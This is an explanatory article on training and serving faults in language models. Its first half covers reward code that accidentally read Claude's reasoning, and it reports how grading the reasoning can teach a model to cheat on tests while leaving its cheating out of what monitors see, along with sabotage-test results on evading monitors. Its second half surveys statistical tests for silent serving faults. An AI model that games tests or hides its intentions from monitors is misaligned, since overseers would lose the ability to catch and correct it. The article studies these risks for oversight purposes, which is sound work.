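When a scoring program sees only the final answer, training favours whatever reasoning leads to good answers and doesn't reward the model for making that reasoning look honest. A person who reads the reasoning can therefore learn something about how the model reached its answer, for instance that it noticed a flaw in a test and decided to exploit it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that optimising the reasoning directly might make it reflect the model's decisions less faithfully.

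If the scoring program reads the reasoning and gives no reward when the model admits to cheating, the model can earn more by cheating less or by no longer mentioning it. The update rule reinforces both. In the table's invented example, a successful attempt earns a reward of 1, a failed one earns 0, and cheating earns 1 unless the scoring program reads an admission. The last two columns apply the formula from the 2019 case, π ∝ ρ · exp(r/β), with β = 0.3.

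| Type of attempt | Before training | After, scorer sees only the result | After, scorer also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 50% | 81.4% | 93.1% |
| Honest failure | 40% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Cheating, mentioned in the reasoning | 8% | 13.0% | 0.5% |
| Cheating, not mentioned | 2% | 3.3% | 3.7% |

If the scorer sees only the result, the model ends up cheating in about 16% of attempts and mentions it in four out of five of those. If the scorer also reads the reasoning, the model cheats in only about 4% of attempts but mentions it in just one out of eight. The second model behaves better, but engineers who counted its admissions would put its cheating rate at 0.5%. With the first model, they would have found most of the cheating and could have repaired the tests that allowed it.

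A developer might accept that trade-off deliberately, but when it happens by accident, people keep treating the reasoning as evidence after it has become less reliable.

### The errors that Anthropic disclosed

On 5 December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report that accompanies the model, to clarify that it still avoided training on the chain of thought. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reported that a technical error had let the chain of thought influence the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (an episode is one attempt at one task). These episodes came disproportionately from later in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

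Opus 4.6 also had a larger error that the card did not mention. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, covers Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model available only to selected customers. It reports that a technical error let reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gives no percentage for either.

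In some of the affected episodes, the reward code included a preference model, which scores text much as a human rater would, and any text in its input can change the score. Extra text would probably make no difference to simpler reward code, such as a program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total.

In its account of the error, Anthropic does not say who found it or how. Before training, the company checked its environments (the tasks, with the software that runs and scores them) for rewards that a model could exploit and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward, and found many problems. During training, monitoring software searched the episodes for signs of misbehaviour. In a test on realistic examples of cheating, a key part of that software detected about 90% of them. As described, neither check inspected the exact text that reached the reward code, which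 might have been the only place this fault was visible.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Mythos 5 that technical errors had again exposed the reasoning in "a small fraction of episodes". The card does not specify whether these were the same errors as before. Anthropic may have begun training Mythos 5 before it found the April error, so the recurrence does not prove that a repair failed.

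Training also exposed the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, to scoring. But the cause seems to have been unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid this, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. If nobody had decided to keep the reasoning out of scoring, the case is closer to a badly chosen objective than to a bug.

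### What an audit of 100 episodes would find

Redwood argues that Anthropic could have noticed the larger error in a few person-hours, while it was training Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Somebody would only have had to read the exact input to the reward code in 100 random episodes. If a share f of all episodes is faulty and an auditor reads n of them, the chance of seeing at least one faulty episode is

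1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For the larger error, f is 0.08. A random sample of 100 episodes would contain eight faulty ones on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0002. The audit would therefore catch the error more than 99.9% of the time. An auditor who overlooked the problem in half of the faulty episodes would still catch it 98% of the time.

The smaller error was much harder to find this way. With f at 0.0001, the highest value Anthropic's figure allows, 100 random episodes would include a faulty one about 1% of the time. A 95% chance of including one would require about 30,000 episodes, compared with 36 for the larger error.

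Redwood suggests concentrating some of the audit on especially influential parts of training, such as the end. The choice of sample can matter a lot. If all the episodes with the smaller error fell in the last 1% of training, a more extreme skew than Anthropic describes, up to 1% of the episodes in that part would be faulty. Checking 100 random episodes from it would then have up to a 63% chance of revealing the error.

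Sampling by type of task could help even more, because both errors were confined to particular types. An auditor who read one episode from every environment would find even an error that is very rare overall, provided it appears in every episode from the faulty environment.

The calculation holds only if the auditor knows the reasoning should not be there. Redwood points out that miscommunication about this may have been part of the problem, as it was with Opus 4. An auditor told only to look for wrong scores might read eight exposed chains of thought and report nothing. Redwood also accepts that an audit is harder before the first training run, when there is no representative sample of episodes. An audit that waited for one might have come too late for Opus 4.6 but in time to protect Mythos Preview.

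### Altering the reasoning and scoring again

Redwood also proposes an automated test. A program changes only Claude's reasoning in a saved episode, then runs the reward code on the original and edited versions. If the reward depends on the reasoning, the two scores can differ.

Like the comparison that exposed the gradient accumulation error, this test doesn't require knowing the correct score, only that two scores should match. It can also run automatically on every environment before training starts. Redwood estimates that it would take a couple of person-weeks to build a process that catches such faults fairly reliably.

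Some scorers are language models that give slightly different scores each time, so a single difference proves little. The program would have to score each version several times and look for a gap larger than the usual variation. Redwood expects that software could often do this, but it would miss a very small influence.

A test that rewords the chain of thought and checks whether the score changes could miss a scorer that reacts only to admissions of cheating. Inserting an admission into an otherwise normal episode would be a better test.

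A spreadsheet checker would pass the test even if it received the reasoning, because it checks only the total. The exposure would do no harm until somebody replaced the checker with a preference model. To detect exposure as well as influence, engineers could put a unique string in the reasoning and search for it in the text that reaches the reward code.

### Whether the exposure changed Claude

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it.

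One result from Opus 4.6 is consistent with the exposure having had an effect. In a test called SHADE-Arena, the model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in its reasoning in 74% of cases, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. In the system card, Anthropic suggested two possible causes: Opus 4.6 had learned from reasoning written by earlier models, and it sometimes wrote similar text in its answers, where the reward could legitimately affect it. The larger exposure error, which Anthropic had not yet disclosed, is a third possible cause. The two models differ in many other ways, so the drop alone cannot show which cause mattered.

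Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6 hid information in the wording of its reasoning. It trained one copy of the model on 11,000 of the model's own mathematical solutions and another on paraphrases of them. The copies performed about equally well on a mathematics competition, so the exact wording did not carry information that the model needed. This is reassuring about secret codes, but the test could not detect an intention that the model had learned to leave out of its reasoning, because a paraphrase would leave it out too.

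After the errors in Mythos 5, Anthropic tested for the problem more directly. One test measured how well a model can control its reasoning on request, for example by never using a certain word. A high score is a bad sign because such a model could also leave out what a monitor needs to see. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own version. Mythos 5 followed such instructions 64% of the time, compared with 78% for Mythos Preview and 30% for Opus 4.8. A different test checked whether the reasoning contained the known steps of a mathematics or physics solution, and Mythos 5 did about as well as other Claude models.

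Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 is probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but no harder than Mythos Preview. The institute, however, expected it to be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models, partly because it completed more harmful side tasks undetected in the institute's sabotage test. Neither set of results isolates the effect of the exposure. To measure that, Anthropic would have to train the same model twice, with and without the error.

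Readers of the Alignment Forum version of the post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, disagreed about whether the error could have had any effect. One argued that a reward for operating a computer or finishing office work depends on whether the task is done, not on the model's reasoning. Another replied that scoring instructions often include general rules of conduct, and that even a scorer judging only the task would naturally mark down a stated plan to cheat. The first reader is probably right about simple checking programs. But some of the reward code used preference models, and Anthropic writes that the exposure would have applied some supervision to the reasoning.

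Redwood does not think these errors are the main reason Claude's reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models. Its post gives more weight to Claude doing some of its thinking in the answer. Because the model doesn't sharply separate reasoning from answers, rewarding good answers can also shape the reasoning.

The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake, but OpenAI later found a similar mistake when it used a program to scan its past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected scorer handled 1.5% of episodes for one of the models, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

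The review also explains why finding no measurable effect is only partly reassuring. Suppose the reasoning makes the reward vary one ten-thousandth as much as it varies overall. Ordinary comparisons of scores would not detect this. Redwood estimates that training on N such episodes would still change the reasoning about as much as training on N/10,000 episodes in which the reward depended on the reasoning alone. For example, 100 million episodes (an invented number) would have about the same effect as 10,000 of the latter. The estimate comes from the theory of simple algorithms with small learning rates, and Redwood knows of no strong evidence against it.

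The effect could also be limited to rare statements. In an example adapted from Redwood's, a model states a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the exposed episodes, and the scorer marks down only those. If 8% of episodes are exposed, the scorer penalizes 80 episodes in a million. The average reward would barely change, and a general test of the reasoning might show no change, but the model could learn to stop stating that goal. Redwood puts the chance that OpenAI's models learned to suppress statements of this kind at about 3%.

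### The argument over Anthropic's process

Redwood considers the repetition of the error worse than the damage it caused. Anthropic had already found one exposure error in Opus 4.6, and Redwood thinks this should have prompted it to rework its process to prevent another. Redwood guesses, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel, that each could make the mistake independently, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all.

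Redwood's wider concern is that developers plan to rely on safety tests to decide whether more powerful models are safe to use. If a company accidentally trains on something it meant to reserve for testing, an unsafe model can pass the test. Redwood expects such accidents to become more common as AI systems do more of the development work, because these systems mainly try to do well in ways that someone might check.

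Anthropic's risk update mentions errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security during the development of Mythos Preview. The company does not believe these errors pose significant safety risks in a model of this capability, but writes that they reflect a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models. It rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

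Redwood also concedes that Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview relies little on readable reasoning, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority. Redwood therefore does not treat the errors as representative of how well Anthropic carries out its safety work, and thinks the company takes more care over the parts that matter most to its plan. The risk update supports Redwood's description of the safety case, since it states that monitoring a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect attempts at harm.

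That concession is slightly too generous. Anthropic also argues that a model with consistent hidden goals would probably reveal them during testing, because it could not reliably keep secrets, even in its reasoning. Training that discourages statements that reveal such goals would weaken this argument. Anthropic lists the 8% exposure among the things that might have affected secret-keeping, and reports only moderate confidence that its monitoring will be reliable in most situations.

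The errors are therefore limited evidence about Anthropic's most important safeguards, but better evidence that the company had no routine check that its training code followed a rule it had stated publicly. It is hard to compare other developers from disclosures alone, since a company that never looks for such errors has none to report. Redwood thanked both Anthropic and OpenAI for publishing their errors.

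Correcting the reward code does not remove every effect of the error, because Anthropic begins training new models partly on reasoning written by older ones. According to the risk update, this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A new model could learn to leave things out in the same way, even if its own reward code never reads its reasoning. Redwood's review therefore advises companies and activists not to focus too much on accidental exposure, since preventing it may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative.

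## Tests that can catch a silent fault, and how many samples they need

Claude's reasoning was exposed in 8% of training episodes, so an auditor could have found the fault by reading a few dozen episodes. A fault that only makes some answers slightly worse is much harder to find, because no single answer proves that anything is broken. Engineers usually look for such faults with a benchmark, but the unaffected answers dilute the fault's effect on the score.

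### Why a benchmark misses a diluted fault

If a fault affects a share f of requests and lowers accuracy on those requests by d, average accuracy falls by f × d. To detect the fall, engineers can give n questions to the system under test and n to a version known to work. A standard approximation for the number of questions they need is

n ≈ 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)² / (f d)²

Here p is the normal accuracy. For a 5% significance level (the chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong), z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power (the chance of detecting a real fault), z₂ is 0.84. When p is 80%, n ≈ 2.51/(f d)².

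The table applies it to the misrouted Claude requests of 2025. Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were, so the loss of 10 percentage points is an assumption.

| Where the questions go | Share affected | Fall in average accuracy | Questions for each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, early August | 0.8% | 0.08 points | 3,900,000 |
| All traffic, worst hour | 16% | 1.6 points | 9,800 |
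| Faulty servers only | 100% | 10 points | 250 |

The formula squares the share, so a fault that is 20 times rarer needs 400 times as many questions. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has 14,042 questions, so engineers would have to run it about 280 times to ask 3.9 million. If the real loss was 20 points, every figure in the last column would be about a quarter as large.

Engineers who don't know which servers are faulty can test each group of servers separately. Testing 20 groups gives 20 chances of a false alarm, so each test needs a stricter significance level, which raises the requirement to about 480 questions per group. The total is 9,600 questions, about 400 times fewer than a test of the mixed traffic would need. OpenAI's Codex team did something similar when it ran evaluations on each type of hardware.

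Testing requests in groups works only if the groups separate the requests affected by the fault from the rest. The servers that gave bad answers in August 2025 were meant for very long requests, so an engineer would have had to think of testing them with short ones. The compiler bug in Claude's token selection depended on batch size and neighbouring operations, so a test that grouped requests by server could still have mixed good and bad answers in the same group.

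### Scoring the same questions twice

The formula above treats the two sets of answers as independent, which wastes information if both versions answer the same questions. Most questions are easy or hard for both versions and add only noise to the comparison. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts Quinn McNemar's 1947 test, which uses only the questions on which the two versions differ.

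Suppose a working version gets 1,600 of 2,000 questions right and a new version gets 1,568. If engineers compare only the totals, a healthy new version would do at least this badly about 11% of the time, so the result is inconclusive. Suppose also that the two versions score differently on 200 questions, of which the new version lost 116 and gained 84. If the new version were healthy, each of those 200 questions would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and at least 116 losses would happen only about 1.4% of the time.

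The saving depends on how often scores change between versions. Kübler and colleagues report that about 10% typically change when engineers optimise a model for speed. At that rate, detecting the diluted faults in the table would take about 3,100 and 1.2 million questions instead of 9,800 and 3.9 million. In one of their experiments, storing numbers less precisely lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.79%. Comparing total scores could not distinguish this drop from noise, but the paired test put the chance of a healthy model doing so badly at about 1 in 60,000. The paired test also detected losses as small as 0.3%. The researchers also removed almost half of one benchmark's questions, those whose scores were unlikely to change, and kept most of the useful ones.

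Anyone who has kept the score for each question can run this test, including customers of closed models. It could have detected the routing bug during its worst hours, but not during its first weeks, when the average score fell by an assumed 0.08 points.

### One clear symptom is worth thousands of scores

A fault is much easier to find if it leaves a mark that healthy answers almost never contain. As in the audit of training episodes, engineers then only need to collect enough answers to include one that is marked. If a share q of the faulty answers contains the mark, the number required for a chance of 1 − δ is

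n = ln(1/δ) / (f q)

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports this result. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and always leaves a mark in the answer, checking 200 answers gives an 80% chance of finding a marked one. The benchmark needs 3.9 million questions for the same chance of detecting the fault. If only one faulty answer in ten has the mark, the test needs 2,000 answers. Halving the share of faulty requests doubles the number of answers needed but quadruples the number of benchmark questions.

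A mark used to detect a fault has to be very rare in healthy answers. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5% in 200 answers, it can appear in at most about one healthy answer in 4,000. Thai characters in a reply to an ordinary English question are probably rare enough. Wrong answers to arithmetic problems are too common, and so are changed replies to a repeated prompt, since batch size alone can change a reply. On servers with batch-invariant kernels, however, any changed reply at temperature 0 would be rare enough to use.

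Zhang and colleagues use the idea to detect a provider that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. Their test, IRIS, prompts a model for short random numbers or strings. Each model's answers are biased in their own way, and a classifier learns these biases from labelled examples. In tests with 17 models, the median number of requests needed to detect a substitute was roughly 64 when it handled 5% of traffic and eight when it handled 40%. These figures come from an analysis of how well IRIS ranked samples with and without substituted responses. The version intended for practical use needed more data. With 80 requests, it detected a 30% substitution 85% of the time in the 218 of 272 model pairs that were different enough to qualify.

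Most serving faults don't change which model is served, and a faulty copy may behave almost the same as a healthy one. The number of requests needed then grows with 1/f² again. IRIS could still tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same open model, apparently because their number formats and kernels differed, but those differences affected all of a provider's traffic.

### Comparing samples of text

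Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024). The tester collects one sample of replies from a trusted source and another from the service, using the same prompts. The trusted source can be the original weights running on the tester's own computer, or the same service at an earlier date.

In their main experiments, the prompts were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, and the model continued each fragment for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. The test counts how many positions contain the same token in two replies to the same prompt. It then computes

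distance = (average matches within the trusted sample) + (average matches within the service's sample) − 2 × (average matches between the samples)

If both samples come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance about zero. In an invented example, averages of 20, 22 and 15 matches give a distance of 20 + 22 − (2 × 15) = 12. To decide whether a distance is too large to be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two samples many times and count how often the shuffled samples give a distance at least as large.

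With an average of ten replies per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with quantized weights or watermarked text. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Even with either precision accepted as correct, the outputs of 11 services differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1.

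All of Perplexity's services failed. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from the original model about as much as the original differs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. All of Together AI's services passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together AI, and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

A failed test shows that the text is different, but not that it is worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy. The test is also poor at detecting rare faults, because if a share f of the replies is faulty, the distance is only f² times its value when every reply is faulty. That is 2.6% for a fault in 16% of requests and 0.0064% for one in 0.8%.

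Customers of closed models can't run the weights themselves to produce a reference sample, so they need outputs saved from before the fault. Few people would have saved any from Claude in July 2025, before it got worse in August.

### Watching one token for months

A text sample contains only the tokens the software happened to draw. Some services also return log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the top few candidate tokens), which contain much more information per request.

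Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the test averages each token's log-probability over repeated requests. It then measures how far each average differs between two periods and takes the mean of the absolute differences. In experiments on small open models, the test could detect a single training update on one example. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing and $332 for a small benchmark.

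The researchers watched 189 services hourly, some for over four months, and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open models, whose users might expect the weights to stay the same. Most of the changes remain unconfirmed. When they asked four providers about earlier changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

Only 23% of the services available through OpenRouter, a marketplace for many providers' models, returned log-probabilities. The test can also miss faults that occur after the model has computed its probabilities. For example, if a service reports the probabilities correctly but then drops the top token, the reported values still look normal. The test would also miss a fault that appears only after several thousand tokens of conversation, because its prompt is a single letter.

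In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token, and send them at temperature 0 or close to it. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and a software change raises one score by 0.05. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 51%. At temperature 0.01, dividing by the temperature turns the 0.05 difference into 5, and the probability rises to 99.3%.

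To find these prompts, the tester sends many random prompts three times each and keeps any that produce more than one answer. The tester then collects 50 reference answers for each of five such prompts, after which each check needs only three new answers per prompt. About three quarters of 131 services had at least one usable prompt. Over 23 days, daily checks of 53 services found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a completely different model.

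A customer of a closed model can run this test if the service allows a low temperature and shows the start of the model's output. Its sensitivity is also a drawback, because a harmless kernel update could shift a near-tie as easily as a serious fault could. The test is most useful as an inexpensive way for engineers to decide when to run a benchmark.

A test that runs continuously also needs protection against false alarms. An hourly test at the 5% significance level would raise about 438 of them a year on a healthy service. The 2025 log-probability study avoided this by reporting a change only when its measure rose 12 standard deviations above the recent average. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses e-values, which accumulate evidence from one check to the next. A typical version multiplies scores whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed.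 The chance that the running product ever reaches 20 on a healthy service is then at most 5%, however many checks are run.

Legitimate differences between providers also cause false alarms. *API-TAIL* (2026), a test for secret substitution, therefore requires a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on every honest provider in its evaluation. It also warns against comparing a service with only one reference installation.

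### Re-running the same answer

Providers can run a much stronger test because they hold the weights and can repeat a calculation on a system they trust. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), short for divergence from reference, shows how to compare the results even though two correct systems round differently.

Many serving programs sample by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce them. In the first section's example, "all" had a score of 1.2 and "the" had 0.9. If the random numbers are −0.1 for "all" and 0.6 for "the", the totals are 1.1 and 1.5, and a correct system returns "the". A verifier whose rounding gives slightly different scores, such as 1.19 and 0.91, still gets "the". If the service returned "all", the verifier records a gap of about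 0.4 between the two tokens' totals.

The verifier processes the finished text in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating it again token by token. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest systems, and most mismatches were near-ties. The verifier detected a switch to 4-bit weights almost without error within 300 tokens. Smaller changes, such as storing information about earlier text in a coarser format, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

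Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a sampling bug that, for 1% of tokens, picked at random from the model's top two or top 32 candidates, regardless of their scores. The test caught both versions on a Llama model. On a mixture-of-experts model, when they pooled results from different types of GPU, the standard measure missed the top-two version, and they had to give more weight to rare, large gaps to catch it. For that model, Hugging Face's software also differed from vLLM about as much as a deliberately coarser format did, so the researchers had to decide whether to accept Hugging Face's output as a correct reference.

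The bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token in Claude would probably have been easy to catch. Suppose a closing bracket has a probability of 0.999 and the service uses top-p sampling with p = 0.99. The bracket is then the only permitted token, so any other output is an error. If the bug replaced one such token in 1,000 (an invented rate), checking about 1,600 of them would give an 80% chance of catching it. The trusted system would have to use exact top-k, since a second copy of the faulty code might repeat the error.

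Users of open models can run this test if the provider lets them set the seed and uses a known sampling method. At temperature 0 they don't need the seed, because a correct system always returns the top token. A dishonest provider could evade the temperature 0 test by serving the full model only at that setting, but the test would still catch an honest mistake. Customers of closed models can't re-run the model, but they could send prompts with one obvious next token at temperature 0. Any other reply would be a clear mark in the sense described above.

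Once a re-run shows a difference, engineers still have to find its source. Gu and colleagues' tool Ekka compares the numbers inside the faulty program with those inside a trusted one, component by component. For each component it calculates

error ratio = (distance of the tested output from a high-precision result) / (distance of the trusted program's ordinary output from the same result)

Ekka divides the tested program's error by the error that ordinary rounding causes, and looks for the first component after which this ratio stays high. If rounding causes an error of 0.02, a program error of 0.03 gives a ratio of 1.5, which is probably harmless, while an error of 0.5 gives a ratio of 25. Ekka identified the cause of real serving faults at the first attempt in 80% of trials, for about $30 per case. It also found four new faults that the developers of vLLM and SGLang confirmed. It needs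 a request that triggers the fault and a trusted version of the same model, and it covers the model code and kernels rather than the whole service.

### Moonshot's test for other companies

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many other companies sell access to these models. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot writes that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across these vendors and that customers had no easy way to check its performance.

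Moonshot's K2 Vendor Verifier mainly tests tool calls, the structured commands with which an agent runs a search or edits a file. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, it sends a fixed set of conversations to a vendor and compares the replies with stored ones from Moonshot's own service. One measure is how closely the vendor's model matches Moonshot's in when it calls a tool. Suppose Moonshot's model calls a tool in 100 conversations and the vendor's in 80, with 60 in common. The F1 score, a standard measure of agreement, is 2 × 60/(100 + 80), or 67%. The other measure is how often the vendor's tool calls have the required format. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached a similarity of only 61–72% in 2025.

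A low score can come from the code around the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's near-perfect verifier results with Kimi K2 on vLLM. It recommends using copies of the model with updated chat templates, the code that turns messages and tool descriptions into the model's input.

Moonshot later released a broader set of tests with its Kimi K2.6 model. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it explains that wrong sampling settings caused many of the strange benchmark scores users had reported. The new tests therefore first check that the vendor enforces the correct temperature and top-p, then run benchmarks that were each chosen to expose a different kind of fault. Competition mathematics problems, for example, require very long answers, which can reveal errors that short questions miss in the stored information about earlier text. The full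 run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives vendors early access to new models so that they can find faults before customers do.

Customers can run the tests themselves, except for one coding benchmark that Moonshot has not released. However, the tests treat Moonshot's own service as correct, so a fault there would become part of the standard. Moonshot also competes with the vendors it ranks, and its announcement promotes its own service. Developers of closed models could publish similar reference replies for testing the cloud companies that resell their models, so customers would no longer have to collect a baseline themselves.

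### User reports as a detector

Users test every language, product and type of task, including combinations no engineer has thought of. They noticed ChatGPT's nonsensical output on the day it appeared, and they ran into Claude Code's idle-session bug by returning to sessions they had left idle.

User complaints are more likely to reveal a fault when the number it adds is large compared with the normal daily variation. Suppose a service has a million users a day and normally gets 1,000 complaints about quality, give or take 200. A fault affects 8,000 users. If it makes answers slightly worse and 1% of those users complain, it adds 80 complaints, which nobody would notice. If it produces nonsense and 30% complain, it adds 2,400, raising the total to more than three times the normal level.

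Consistent with this, Anthropic did not investigate the complaints of early August 2025 until they became more frequent and persistent late that month.

The content of a complaint can be more useful than the number of complaints. One screenshot of a Thai greeting in an English answer is strong evidence, while "Claude seems dumber today" is weak evidence even if hundreds of people write it. A saved conversation is better if the provider can trace it to the server that produced it, as OpenAI arranged for Codex. Engineers could then re-run the conversation on a trusted system to find out whether the server or the model was at fault.

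### Which tests fit the recorded faults

The table shows which faults each test would probably have caught or missed. These are inferences from how the tests and faults work, and no experiment has confirmed them.

| Test | Who can run it | Probably caught | Probably missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark on each group of servers | Provider | Misrouted Claude requests, if the questions were short | Lost reasoning in Claude Code |
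| Search for unexpected characters | Provider, or a customer with many answers | Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers | Misrouted Claude requests |
| Model Equality Testing | Anyone with the weights or an earlier sample | Gemma 3 fault in vLLM | Misrouted Claude requests at 0.8% |
| Log-probability tracking | Anyone whose provider returns log-probabilities | Older Codex hardware, if OpenAI tested each type | Claude's missing top token |
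| Near-tied prompts | Anyone who can set a low temperature | Older Codex hardware, if OpenAI tested each type | Lost reasoning in Claude Code |
| Re-run with the same seed | Provider, or users of some open models | Claude's missing top token, ChatGPT's nonsense | Lost reasoning in Claude Code |
| K2 Vendor Verifier | Moonshot, vendors and customers | Outdated Kimi K2 chat templates | Faults in Moonshot's own service |
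| User reports | Anyone | ChatGPT's nonsense | Reward code that read Claude's reasoning |

Even the exact re-run would have missed the bug that lost Claude Code's reasoning, because the model would have correctly produced the same tokens from the same incomplete conversation. To catch the bug, Anthropic would have had to compare the input with the full history. The Codex team did a check of this kind when it compared raw tokens across software versions.

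Tests of a running service also can't reveal most training faults, since a damaged model can be served perfectly. To find those faults, developers need to check the training itself by comparing two runs that should give the same loss, applying learned rules such as TrainCheck's, or recalculating a reward after altering the reasoning. The mismatch between trainer and sampler is an exception, because a re-run compares what one program chose with what another would have chosen. MiniMax found its fault with much the same comparison.
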